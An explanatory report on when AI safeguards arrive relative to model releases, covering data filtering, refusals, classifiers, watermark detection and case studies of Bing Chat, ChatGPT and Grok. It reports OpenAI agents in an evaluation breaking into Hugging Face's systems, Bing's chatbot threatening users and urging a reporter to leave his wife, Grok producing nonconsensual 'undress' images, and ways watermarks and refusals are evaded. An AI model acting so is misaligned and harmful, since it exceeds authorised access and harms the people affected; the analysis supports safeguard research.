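# When AI safeguards arrive: before, at or after the release of a model

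## What safeguards exist, and at which points can they be put in place?

An AI safeguard is any measure that makes harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. It can be part of the model itself, the software around it, or the rules about who may use it. Most current safeguards concern general-purpose models, which learn from large amounts of text, images and code and can then answer questions, write software or carry out long tasks with little supervision. Much of the knowledge that would help an attacker can also help a vaccine researcher or a network defender, so developers cannot simply leave it all out and instead combine several partial protections. Some of these have to be in place before training starts, while developers can add others long after the public has begun to use the model.

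Which safeguards can be used, and when, depends largely on who holds the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn a request into an answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it.

### The layers of protection

The earliest safeguard is to remove documents that would teach a dangerous skill from the training data, so that the model never acquires it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology relevant to weapons. They trained models from scratch with 6.9 billion parameters, a small number by current standards. They used a keyword list to flag suspicious documents and a small text classifier to select which of those to drop. This filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to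 train the missing knowledge back in for up to 10,000 steps, whereas earlier protections had failed within several hundred. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied with a request, and the test questions were harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge, so the result provides little direct evidence about real attacks.

The next safeguard is training the model to refuse some requests. Developers do this once the model has its general knowledge, as part of further training in how to behave. Users look for wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get round this training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the preparations for the model GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyberattack jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, current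 methods change a model's surface behaviour but don't remove its underlying capabilities.

Classifiers are separate models or probes that label inputs, outputs or whole conversations as allowed or not, so that the service can block or review them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers resisted universal jailbreaks (single methods that work across many requests) through thousands of hours of attacks by human testers. A probe reads the model's internal activity rather than its text. Probes are fast and take little compute, but developers generally have to retrain them for each new version of a model, so they can't finish a probe until the model itself is nearly finished.

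Account monitoring tracks what a user does across requests over time. Astra refuses a broader range of risky cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. Access controls determine who may use the model or its most dangerous functions. Fortune (2026) reported that a small group of "alpha testers" would have Astra's full cybersecurity capabilities. The group would include the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, which gives vetted users fewer restrictions. OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

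Age checks identify minors so that a service can treat them differently. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, claims that the model applies age-appropriate boundaries to users under 18 more consistently than its predecessor. These boundaries depend on the accuracy of the age check, because the service has to work out who is under 18 before the model can apply them.

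Trust tools help people who may never use the model tell where a piece of content came from. They include watermarks, which are faint patterns in the pixels of an image, the sound of a recording or the word choices of a text, as well as signed metadata and detectors. People can remove or forge watermarks and metadata, and detectors have limited success, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the scientific evidence.

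Nearly all the safeguards described so far depend on the developer controlling every copy of the model's weights. A thief could remove them from a stolen model, so securing the weights is a separate safeguard. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the copies of the weights that it saves during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

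### The stages of a model's life

A developer first trains a model and then deploys it internally, which means using it inside the company before or without releasing it. A limited release gives access to selected outside users, and a general release gives access to any paying or registered user. Some developers also publish the weights for download, which makes the model "open-weight". A model can skip stages or stop at any of them.

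| Layer | Earliest point | After general release on the developer's servers | After publication of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Before training | Only by training a new model | Too late for the copies already out |
| Trained refusals | Late in training | The developer can update them for everyone | Users can train them away and ignore updates |
| Classifiers | Internal deployment | The developer can add or replace them | Only where whoever runs the copy chooses to |
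| Account monitoring | Internal deployment | Possible, and better informed by real use | The developer sees nothing; hosting services see part |
| Access controls | Internal deployment | Possible for future use | The developer can no longer exclude anyone |
| Age checks | First release to outside users | Possible | Only in each separate app or service |
| Trust tools | Before the first output circulates | Possible for new content only | Users can switch off or remove the marking |
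| Security of the weights | First saved checkpoint | Possible, but no cure for a past theft | Pointless for that model |

Data filtering is the hardest safeguard to add late, because it has to happen before the model is trained. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a developer who discovers after launch that a topic should have been left out of the data has a strong reason not to start again. The alternative is "unlearning", further training that suppresses a particular skill, but it is a weak substitute for now. The Frontier Model Forum warns that modest retraining may restore what the developer removed.

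Internal deployment needs protection because someone may steal the weights, and because a model that acts through software tools can do damage even without a malicious user. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were running a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked the incident to a more urgent need for monitoring, containment and alignment (keeping the model to what its developers intend and authorise) at every stage of training. For Astra, OpenAI lists stricter isolation, monitoring of the model's full activity and an alignment evaluation that the model must pass before internal use.

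Company policy partly determines how early such measures are required. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that links safeguards to capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of dangerous ability. In OpenAI's framework, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a model at the "High" threshold needs security controls during development and safeguards against severe harm before deployment. At "Critical" it needs safeguards during development too, whether or not the company plans to release it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' frameworks. All twelve covered deployment measures and eleven covered security of the model weights, but only eight set conditions for halting development. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers the period before release.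 The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu commits signatories to safety mitigations "along the entire model lifecycle", and the law firm BCLP's examples include filtering training data, changing model behaviour and staging access.

A limited release lets a developer learn from a few users while it is still testing the protections for everyone else. The Frontier Model Forum describes rollouts that begin with partners under strict monitoring and widen to verified customers, then researchers, then the public, with each group's use informing the next step. Account monitoring benefits most, because a developer cannot study customer behaviour until it has customers.

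When a developer hosts a model, it can still change almost all the safeguards around that model after general release. For example, it can install a better classifier that covers every user by the next day. It cannot change outputs that people already have, such as saved answers or images the model made before the developer added a watermark.

Developers lose most of their safeguards once they publish a model's weights. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual safeguards for a model of intermediate risk (identity checks on users, restrictions on inputs and outputs, and oversight of where the model runs) all depend on the developer controlling the connection between user and model. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, publishes open-weight models itself, so the point comes partly from a developer it applies to. Guard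 models released with the weights still help honest users avoid accidents, and hosting platforms can take down harmful variants, but anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the guard model or the platform. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly places tests for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, before release.

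Open weights also have benefits for safety, because they allow outside researchers to find flaws that the developer missed and defenders to adapt the model on their own machines. Tse and colleagues argue that this can strengthen society's defences, provided that defenders adapt faster than attackers do. However, after releasing the weights, the developer can no longer make a fix that reaches every copy.

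### Lag, and why exposure matters more than days

Lag is the time between people's first exposure to a capability and a working safeguard for it. It is negative if the safeguard came first. Exposure does not always begin on release day. For example, an internal evaluation exposed Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents.

Days alone are a poor measure of what a lag costs. Eight weeks during which fifty vetted testers use a model differ from eight weeks during which the whole public does. A better measure is the number of harmful attempts that got through and that the missing safeguard would have stopped:

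exposure = requests per week × harmful share × share the safeguard would stop, added up over the weeks of lag

In an invented example, a service receives 10 million requests a week, of which 1 in 100,000, or 100 a week, is harmful. A classifier would stop 90% of these. If it arrives eight weeks late, 8 × 90 = 720 attempts that it would have stopped get through. Another 80 would have got past it anyway. If use doubles after week four, the first four weeks contribute 360 and the last four 720, for a total of 1,080 attempts that the classifier would have stopped.

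A shorter lag can let through more such attempts than a longer one. With the same invented rates, a service with 100 million requests a week lets through 900 in one week, more than the smaller service with steady use does in eight. A release limited to 1% of the smaller service's traffic lets through about seven in eight weeks. That lower number is much of the argument for starting small, but the argument holds only if the selected users are no more dangerous than the rest.

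The sum gives a clumsy attempt at fraud the same weight as serious help with a weapon, and it counts attempts that may not lead to harm. It also assumes that the harmful share is constant, although a new capability may attract abusers early or only after word has spread. For published weights, the sum has no natural end, because a later safeguard on the developer's servers does not affect copies already released. Outsiders can rarely get the numbers needed to calculate the sum for a real service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers monitor risks and how well their mitigations work.

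### Three meanings of "in place"

A developer may call a safeguard "in place" after announcing it, after switching it on, or after tests have shown that it works. The three dates often differ, and a lag ends only when the safeguard is both running and effective.

Work on safeguards can be announced weeks before the safeguards begin to protect the public, as happened with Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had scaled up robustness testing of the model's safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it judged the safeguards sufficient for release and gave some test results. Release began on 3 September, so the model was not public in the weeks after the August announcement either.

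A safeguard may be active in some places and not in others. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran retrospective tests and concluded that the safeguards then protecting its public products would have prevented it. If OpenAI's own conclusion is right, those safeguards were already running for customers while the evaluation went ahead without them. A safeguard can also run without stopping anything. OpenAI conducted one of its Astra evaluations with safeguards in "observation-only mode" to see what the model would do.

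Of the three, proof that a safeguard works is the hardest to assign a date to. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers test each control alone and then all of them together, since controls that work separately can fail in combination. It also recommends that they keep testing after launch, because attackers find new methods and a safeguard that passed earlier tests may no longer pass.

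In the invented example, suppose the classifier goes live after two weeks, but a flaw lets it stop only 45% of harmful attempts until it is repaired at the end of week eight. In the first two weeks, 180 attempts get through that a working classifier would have stopped. In the next six, the flaw lets through another 45 a week, or 270, for a total of 450. Someone who recorded only the day the classifier went live would count 180.

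## When did watermarks and detection tools arrive, compared with the generators they cover?

Generators have usually reached the public months or years before the tools for recognising their output. The main exceptions are the largest GPT-2 text model in 2019, the video generator Sora 2 in 2025 and the Claude models that Anthropic has launched since August 2026, though each has a caveat. The table shows the lag from a generator's first public release to the tool's arrival, regardless of how well the tool worked.

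| Generator | Public release | Trust tool | Tool arrived | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | February 2019 | Basic detector | May 2019 | 3 months |
| GPT-2, largest version | November 2019 | Detector, about 95% detection | November 2019 | None |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | Text classifier | January 2023, withdrawn July 2023 | 2 months, then no tool |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | Text watermark, EU only | Announced October 2026 | At least 46 months |
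| Google's chatbot (Bard, later Gemini) | March 2023 | SynthID text watermark | Announced May 2024 | About 14 months |
| DALL-E 3 | October 2023 | Signed metadata | February 2024 | About 4 months |
| DALL-E 3 | October 2023 | Image classifier, selected testers only | May 2024 | About 7 months |
| DALL-E 3 and its successors | October 2023 | Invisible watermark and public checker | May 2026 | About 31 months |
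| Sora 2 | 2025 | Visible mark and signed metadata | At launch | None, but others soon removed the marks |
| Claude models launched since August 2026 | From August 2026 | Text watermark | At launch | None for the mark; no public detector |

### How the tools work

The simplest kind of detector is a classifier that developers train on examples of human and machine output to recognize differences in style. Anyone can build one at any time without help from the company that runs the generator, and it can be used on content made before the detector existed. But its results are guesses based on style, so it can mistake careful human writing for machine output.

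A text watermark works differently because the developer deliberately adds the signal. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every candidate a probability and draws one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where either "overcast" or "grey" would fit. Normally a random number settles the choice, but with a watermark that number is computed from a secret key and the previous few words. Readers don't notice a difference, but anyone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the text follows them more closely than expected by chance.

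In Gumbel-max, a well-known watermark design, the key gives each candidate word *w* a number Z(*w*), drawn from a fixed probability distribution. The model picks the word with the largest value of log P(*w*) + Z(*w*), where P(*w*) is the word's ordinary probability. Averaged over all possible keys, each word is chosen exactly as often as it would be without the watermark. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes a detector for textGrain, the newer watermark that OpenAI uses. The detector converts the key's number for each word in the text into a value Y between 0 and 1. Y is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range if the text is unrelated to the key, but tends to be closer to 1 if the text is watermarked.

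The detector then adds up −ln(1 − Y) over all the tokens. For unrelated text each term averages 1, so a passage of 400 tokens scores about 400, give or take 20. To flag only 1% of unmarked passages, the threshold must be about 448, or 1.12 per token. At 200 tokens it rises to about 1.17 per token, so shorter texts need a stronger signal per token. The signal is also weaker where the model has no real choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" only one word is right, so facts, sums and most computer code carry a weak mark or none.

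Signed metadata is a note attached to a file that records which tool made the file and what edits followed. Most large companies follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that includes software firms, camera makers and news organisations. The company signs the note cryptographically, and anyone can check the signature. The check fails if someone alters the note, which makes a false match very unlikely, but taking a screenshot or changing the file format is enough to lose the note.

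Developers have to add both kinds of mark when the content is made, because they can't reach the copies that people already have. A style-based detector can examine those copies, but it can't add the missing mark. The program that reads a watermark can be released later, because it will work on everything marked since marking began. Only a delay in marking therefore leaves a permanent gap.

### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

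OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues a passage of text, in February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company was withholding the trained model over concerns about malicious use and publishing a much smaller one instead. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes the plan to release four sizes in stages, so that findings from the smaller models could inform decisions about the larger ones. OpenAI released the version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

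With the May release, OpenAI also published a basic detector and a collection of text written by the larger models, so outside researchers could start work on recognising a model they couldn't yet run. OpenAI released a better detector with the largest model in November, and it caught about 95% of that model's text. OpenAI said this was not accurate enough to use alone and recommended combining it with metadata, human judgment and public education. It gave no separate rate for false alarms. It also found that text from larger models was harder to classify, and that detectors trained on such text were more reliable. A developer has that text before anyone else does, so the developer will probably build the first detector.

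The timing looks slightly worse once the other model sizes are counted. In a survey by Cornell University, people gave text from the largest model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version public since August. Most of the ability to produce convincing text was therefore public before the better detector. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November, so the delay may have done little harm.

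OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 but did not release a text classifier until 31 January 2023, after weeks of argument in schools and colleges about cheating. Fortune (2023) quoted Jan Leike, then head of OpenAI's alignment team, as saying that the method "is imperfect and it will be wrong sometimes". On a set of English test passages, the classifier recognised 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, according to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023).

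Suppose a teacher checks 100 essays, 20 of them written by AI. At those rates, the classifier flags about 5 of the 20 AI-written essays and about 7 of the 80 written by students. More than half of the flags are therefore wrong, and about 15 AI-written essays get through. If no student had used AI, the classifier would still flag about 9 essays. Correct flags outnumber wrong ones only when more than about a quarter of the class has used AI. About 17% of the essays that pass are AI-written, compared with 20% of all the essays, so a clean result is hardly more useful than a flag.

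Real essays might give somewhat different numbers. OpenAI said that the tool did better on longer texts and very badly on those under 1,000 characters, and the figures are the company's own. Still, a teacher could not have used it safely, and OpenAI had warned from the start against using it as the main basis for a decision. The company withdrew the tool on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* adds that students face a further difficulty because an AI detector gives only a verdict, whereas a plagiarism checker can produce the copied source.

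### Images, video and Google's SynthID

Marking came sooner for images. OpenAI opened DALL-E 3, its image generator, to ChatGPT's paying users in October 2023. It began attaching C2PA metadata to its images in February 2024, first on the website and for outside developers and then, by 12 February, on phones, according to TechYes, but never added it to images from the first four months.

A classifier could examine those older images. In May 2024 OpenAI invited research laboratories and journalism nonprofits to apply to test one. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) reports that, in internal tests, the classifier recognised about 98% of DALL-E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images that no AI had made. These results are far better than the text classifier's. The image classifier was worse at telling generators apart, and attributed 5–10%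 of images from other companies' models to DALL-E 3.

The public did not get its own image checker until May 2026, when OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced one together with an invisible watermark in the pixels. The watermark can survive a screenshot that destroys the metadata. If the checker finds no signal, the result is inconclusive, because someone may have stripped the marks.

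OpenAI has sometimes had watermarks ready at or before a model's release. Voice Engine, its model for imitating voices, already had an audio watermark while only a few outside users could try it. Sora 2 had marks from launch in 2025, but other people soon removed them, and the visible mark was no help to viewers who saw a copy without it.

SynthID, the invisible watermark that OpenAI adopted for images, comes from Google DeepMind. Google introduced it for images in 2023 and extended it to text and video in May 2024 (Language Log, *Watermarking AI output, again*). By October 2024, Google was using the text version in its Gemini chatbot and had published the code for others to use. Google said the text version could work on as few as three sentences, but admitted that it struggled with short, rewritten or translated text and with answers to factual questions (TechYes, 2024).

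Google DeepMind also tested whether the watermark made answers worse, by serving a watermarked model to part of Gemini's live traffic and comparing how often users pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The consultancy NineTwoThree puts the number of responses at nearly 20 million. According to Anthropic's account of the 2024 *Nature* paper, the ratings showed no statistically significant difference, and human judges who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Anthropic uses a version of the same method and has an interest in that result, but a live trial of this size is good evidence that readers don't notice the mark. The trial didn't test whether the mark survives editing, or whether people would avoid a chatbot they knew was marking their text.

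Verification tools again arrived later than the watermarks they check. According to the personal blog SimpMusic, Google was still extending its verification tools to Search, Gemini and the Chrome browser in 2026. The blog also repeats Google's figure of more than 100 billion watermarked images and videos.

### Why developers held tools back

OpenAI could have marked ChatGPT's text much earlier than it did. It hired a researcher to work on text watermarking in 2022, according to its case study for the Partnership on AI (2024), a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups. In August 2024 the company confirmed that it had a working method, which it called highly accurate, and that it was still considering alternatives, and it gave several reasons for waiting.

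One was evasion. OpenAI said the method coped with local changes such as paraphrasing, but that translation or rewording by another model defeated it. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* reports later figures from OpenAI's tests of textGrain on passages of 400 tokens. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from about 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. Each replaced word can also weaken the signal in the words that follow, because the key's numbers depend on the preceding words.

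Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that textGrain is also harder to detect after heavy editing than Gumbel-max. They consider a text of *n* tokens in which a share *n*^(−p) still carries the watermark and the model's uncertainty about the next word shrinks as *n*^(−q). For long texts, textGrain, at least in its basic form, is detectable only if p + q is below 1/2, while Gumbel-max is detectable if 2p + q is below 1. With 10,000 tokens and q = 1/4, the model gives the most likely next word a probability of roughly 90%. Ignoring constants, about 10% of the tokens must still carry the watermark for textGrain to be detectable, compared with about 3% for Gumbel-max.

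One reason to accept that loss is that Gumbel-max tends to give everyone who types the same prompt the same answer, while textGrain leaves the model some randomness of its own. However, the two researchers also construct an artificial scheme that gives up no more randomness than textGrain and stays detectable where textGrain does not, so the loss comes from textGrain's particular design. The researchers work at the University of Pennsylvania, as does one of textGrain's designers, so their check is only partly independent.

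Evasion is a good reason not to rely on a watermark to catch a determined cheat, but a weaker reason to have no watermark, because many people paste text without changing it. OpenAI also applied this argument inconsistently, since in February 2024 it started adding metadata to images, which is even easier to lose. OpenAI said it had put images and sound first because people widely considered them riskier.

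The second worry was false accusations. OpenAI argued, correctly, that even a low error rate would produce many wrong flags across a large volume of text. At the 1% it now aims for with textGrain, a million unwatermarked passages would give 10,000 false alarms. But a watermark's error rate is partly a matter of choice. In the 400-token example, raising the detection threshold from 1.12 to about 1.20 per token would cut false alarms from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 10,000, but would miss more watermarked text. Even at 1%, the teacher with 100 essays would do much better than in 2023. If the 20 AI-written essays were unedited, watermarked and 400 tokens long, OpenAI's best reported detection rate of 95% would mean 19 correct flags and about one wrong one. If a quarter of the words had been swapped, there would be about 3 correct flags and still about one wrong one.

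OpenAI also feared that a watermark would stigmatize non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid. This concern is more convincing, and more accurate detection wouldn't remove it. Anthropic says that its watermark doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it, and that a translation by Claude is watermarked throughout. If a student wrote an essay in Spanish and had Claude translate it, a detector would be correct to flag the translation, but the student might be punished unfairly.

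The remaining reason was commercial, and OpenAI left it out of its public explanation in August 2024. Willison (2024), quoting the *Wall Street Journal*, describes internal documents about an April 2023 survey in which people worldwide favoured an AI detection tool by four to one. But in a survey of ChatGPT users, almost 30% said they would use it less if it marked their text, according to Search Engine Journal. Survey answers are a poor guide to whether users will leave, and the Gemini trial doesn't settle the question. A company can reasonably fear losing users if it marks text and its rivals don't, but it has less reason to now that the EU requires all of them to do so.

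### Coverage in late 2026

That legal duty, more than any technical advance, set the dates of the latest launches. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it was adding its text watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act, and that it would do so worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the mark by region. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text marking, including several released before August. The mark may be unreliable on six of the older models if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks its words. The detector was still open only to selected businesses and to eligible organisations such as regulators, newsrooms, researchers and educational bodies.

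OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, announced a narrower start, with a watermark only for EU users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Companies that build on OpenAI's models can switch marking on for some models, but it is off by default. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector. A month after the announcement, the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) could not confirm that the watermark had reached individual users.

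Watermarking and detection are further along for images and sound. OpenAI's public tool has checked supported audio as well as images since 31 July 2026. InfoQ (2026) found that the large providers had converged on C2PA metadata for media files, with Meta among those attaching it. Google marks most of its AI-generated text, images, audio and video with SynthID, according to Information Age.

Coverage is weakest for text that is short or not in English. OpenAI's detector finds about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages on a favourable subject such as psychology, and far fewer on mathematics. In Desmarais's *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.'s New Rules*, Xiang Li, who helped design textGrain, calls the trouble with short passages a "basic limitation" of text watermarks. The Czech news site Lupa.cz reports in *Nevymahatelné nařízení EU* that detection falls to between 42%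 and 69% in European languages other than English, even when the text is unedited. The same article notes that hundreds of freely downloadable models don't watermark their output. Style-based detectors are still the only option for text from these models, as they were for GPT-2.

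## Why are some safeguards added only after release?

Developers who add a safeguard late usually argue that nobody can know which protections a model needs until people are using it. OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment". The company releases a system, watches how people use and misuse it, and improves the protections for that system and the next one. The fullest statement of this argument is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from early 2025.

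### The reasons developers give

One reason is that some harms appear only in real use. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said the Bing chatbot's strange behaviour in February 2023 would have been "impossible to discover in the lab". OpenAI's experience with GPT-3, an earlier text model, is decent evidence for the general claim. When OpenAI opened the model to outside developers in 2020, it worried a good deal about political disinformation. By March 2022 it had caught people misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including some it had not expected, such as spam for dubious medical products.

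*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a more recent example. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff saw failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. The company took the episode as support for iterative deployment, but since the model was only in internal use, the episode supports a long internal trial at least as strongly as an early public release.

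Developers also say that they need real traffic to build better safeguards. OpenAI writes that deployment "guides the research for the next generation of safety measures". For classifiers, the reason is that the share of flags that are correct depends on how common harmful requests are, which a developer can only guess before release. If a classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, almost half of its flags are correct when 1 request in 100 is harmful, but fewer than 1 in 100 are correct when 1 request in 10,000 is harmful.

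In its broadest argument, OpenAI says it wants to "give society time to adapt to changes", and it thinks people adapt better to a series of small steps than to one large one. This argument depends on how OpenAI expects AI to develop. It used to expect a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones, which would mean developers should treat today's models with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. It now expects steady progress, so that each model is practice for the next and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

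In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) collected several objections to gradual rollouts. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said the method works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. If a new model differs a lot from the last one, the old lessons may not carry over. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, objected that gradual rollouts can expose the public to dangerous behaviour before the developer has dealt with it. He called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public".

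OpenAI attributed its 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2 to an old view of AI progress as discontinuous. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who took part in the decision, replied that the staged release of GPT-2 was itself iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each step. He worried that OpenAI's new account put the burden of proof on whoever wants to wait, so that a company keeps releasing models unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

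That worry seems fair, though the post is less one-sided than its critics suggest. OpenAI also wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it might limit some future models to trusted users. Almost any order of release and safeguard would be consistent with the post as a whole, so judging the policy requires looking at what developers did.

Two further reasons have less to do with learning, and the first is competition. A developer can think a release is premature and still expect that waiting would only send its users to a less careful rival. When Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, presented the Bing chatbot, he said, "The race starts today." OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

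The other reason is that strict filters block harmless users. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company's mental health restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful to "many users who had no mental health problems". A developer who launches with loose filters and tightens them where problems appear will annoy fewer people than one who launches with strict filters, provided the early problems are minor.

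### Bing Chat, February 2023

Microsoft opened the Bing chatbot, which ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, to people on a waiting list on 7 February 2023. Within days, users were posting conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. On 15 February Microsoft acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could reply in a tone Microsoft had not intended. The next day the *New York Times* published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot declared its love for a reporter and urged him to leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five questions per session and 50 per day. Users complained, and four days later Microsoft raised the limits to six and 60.

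The lag was ten days, and the harm was mostly embarrassment and some distress. But Microsoft had earlier warnings. In November 2022 a user who had come across a test version of the chatbot complained on Microsoft's support forum that it was rude. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had also cautioned Microsoft against moving too fast. Scott may be right that nobody would have found the problem in ordinary laboratory testing, where testers try short prompts one after another, but a tester who kept talking for two hours would have had a good chance of finding it.

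The safeguard was a counter that Microsoft could have built at any time, but the company did not know where to set the limit. Usage data showed that trouble began at around 15 questions and that most people had their answer within five. Real traffic was therefore useful, as proponents of early release claim. But Microsoft could have got most of the benefit while exposing fewer people to the problem, by launching with a low cap and giving a few testers longer sessions to find out where conversations went wrong.

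### ChatGPT and teenagers, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without checking users' ages. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to the service in Italy, partly for this reason. The service resumed in April after OpenAI began asking Italian users to declare their age, and the authority told the company to introduce a proper age verification system by the end of September 2023. Another warning from outside OpenAI came in October 2024, when the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, a rival chatbot company, over his conversations with one of its characters.

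Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him and that no one stepped in even though OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. In the lawsuit, OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

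OpenAI announced new safeguards soon after the suit. On the day of the suit, it acknowledged that its protections could become less reliable in long conversations. A week later it promised parental controls within a month, and it launched them on 29 September. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours, switch off some features and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. In mid-September OpenAI announced age prediction, which uses a person's behaviour and account details to estimate whether they are under 18. It began introducing age prediction in January 2026.

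OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT 34 months after its release and age prediction after about 38 months. It could probably have foreseen the harm earlier. A regulator raised the lack of age checks within four months of the release. In February 2023, Microsoft publicly described how a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology went wrong in long conversations, the same general weakness that OpenAI acknowledged 30 months later.

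Parental controls were not new either, since phones, games consoles and video services had offered them for years. Age prediction is more likely to need data from real users, because a developer has to learn how teenagers' use differs from adults'. But OpenAI had enormous traffic from early 2023. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Such an estimate requires real users, and OpenAI had had them for almost three years.

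If the Raines' allegation about the 377 flags is correct, OpenAI already had a working classifier but lacked a rule for what should happen after a flag. More data would not have fixed that problem.

It is less clear how much the new measures help. Parental controls protect only teenagers who agree to link their accounts and stay signed in. Age prediction covers everyone with an account, but OpenAI will treat some adults as children and some children as adults. It does ease the conflict Altman described, because OpenAI can now keep strict limits for teenagers without imposing them on every adult.

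### Grok, 2025 and 2026

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now SpaceXAI. It has its own app and website, and an account on the social network X, where anyone can ask it to alter a picture and it posts the result publicly.

On 4 August 2025 xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "Spicy" setting for sexual content. A journalist at The Verge got topless videos of Taylor Swift on her first try, without asking for nudity. Ten days later, fifteen organisations called for an official investigation in the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025). When they tested the tool, it did not offer the Spicy setting for real photographs uploaded by users. The groups warned that xAI could remove this limit at any moment, and that doing so "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

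Staff had seen the problem even earlier. For *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post* investigation, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. From the spring of 2025 onwards, one who worked on the image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. In June, a post on X about such images got more than 27 million views. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children and celebrities. At xAI, the team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three people for most of the year. xAI still built its editing tools into X in December, for anyone with an account.

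People began mass-producing images with Grok in late December 2025, and the number grew sharply on the 31st, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. On 8 January 2026 X restricted image creation to paying users, and the number of images fell. The following week X said that nobody could use Grok's X account to make images of real people in revealing clothing.

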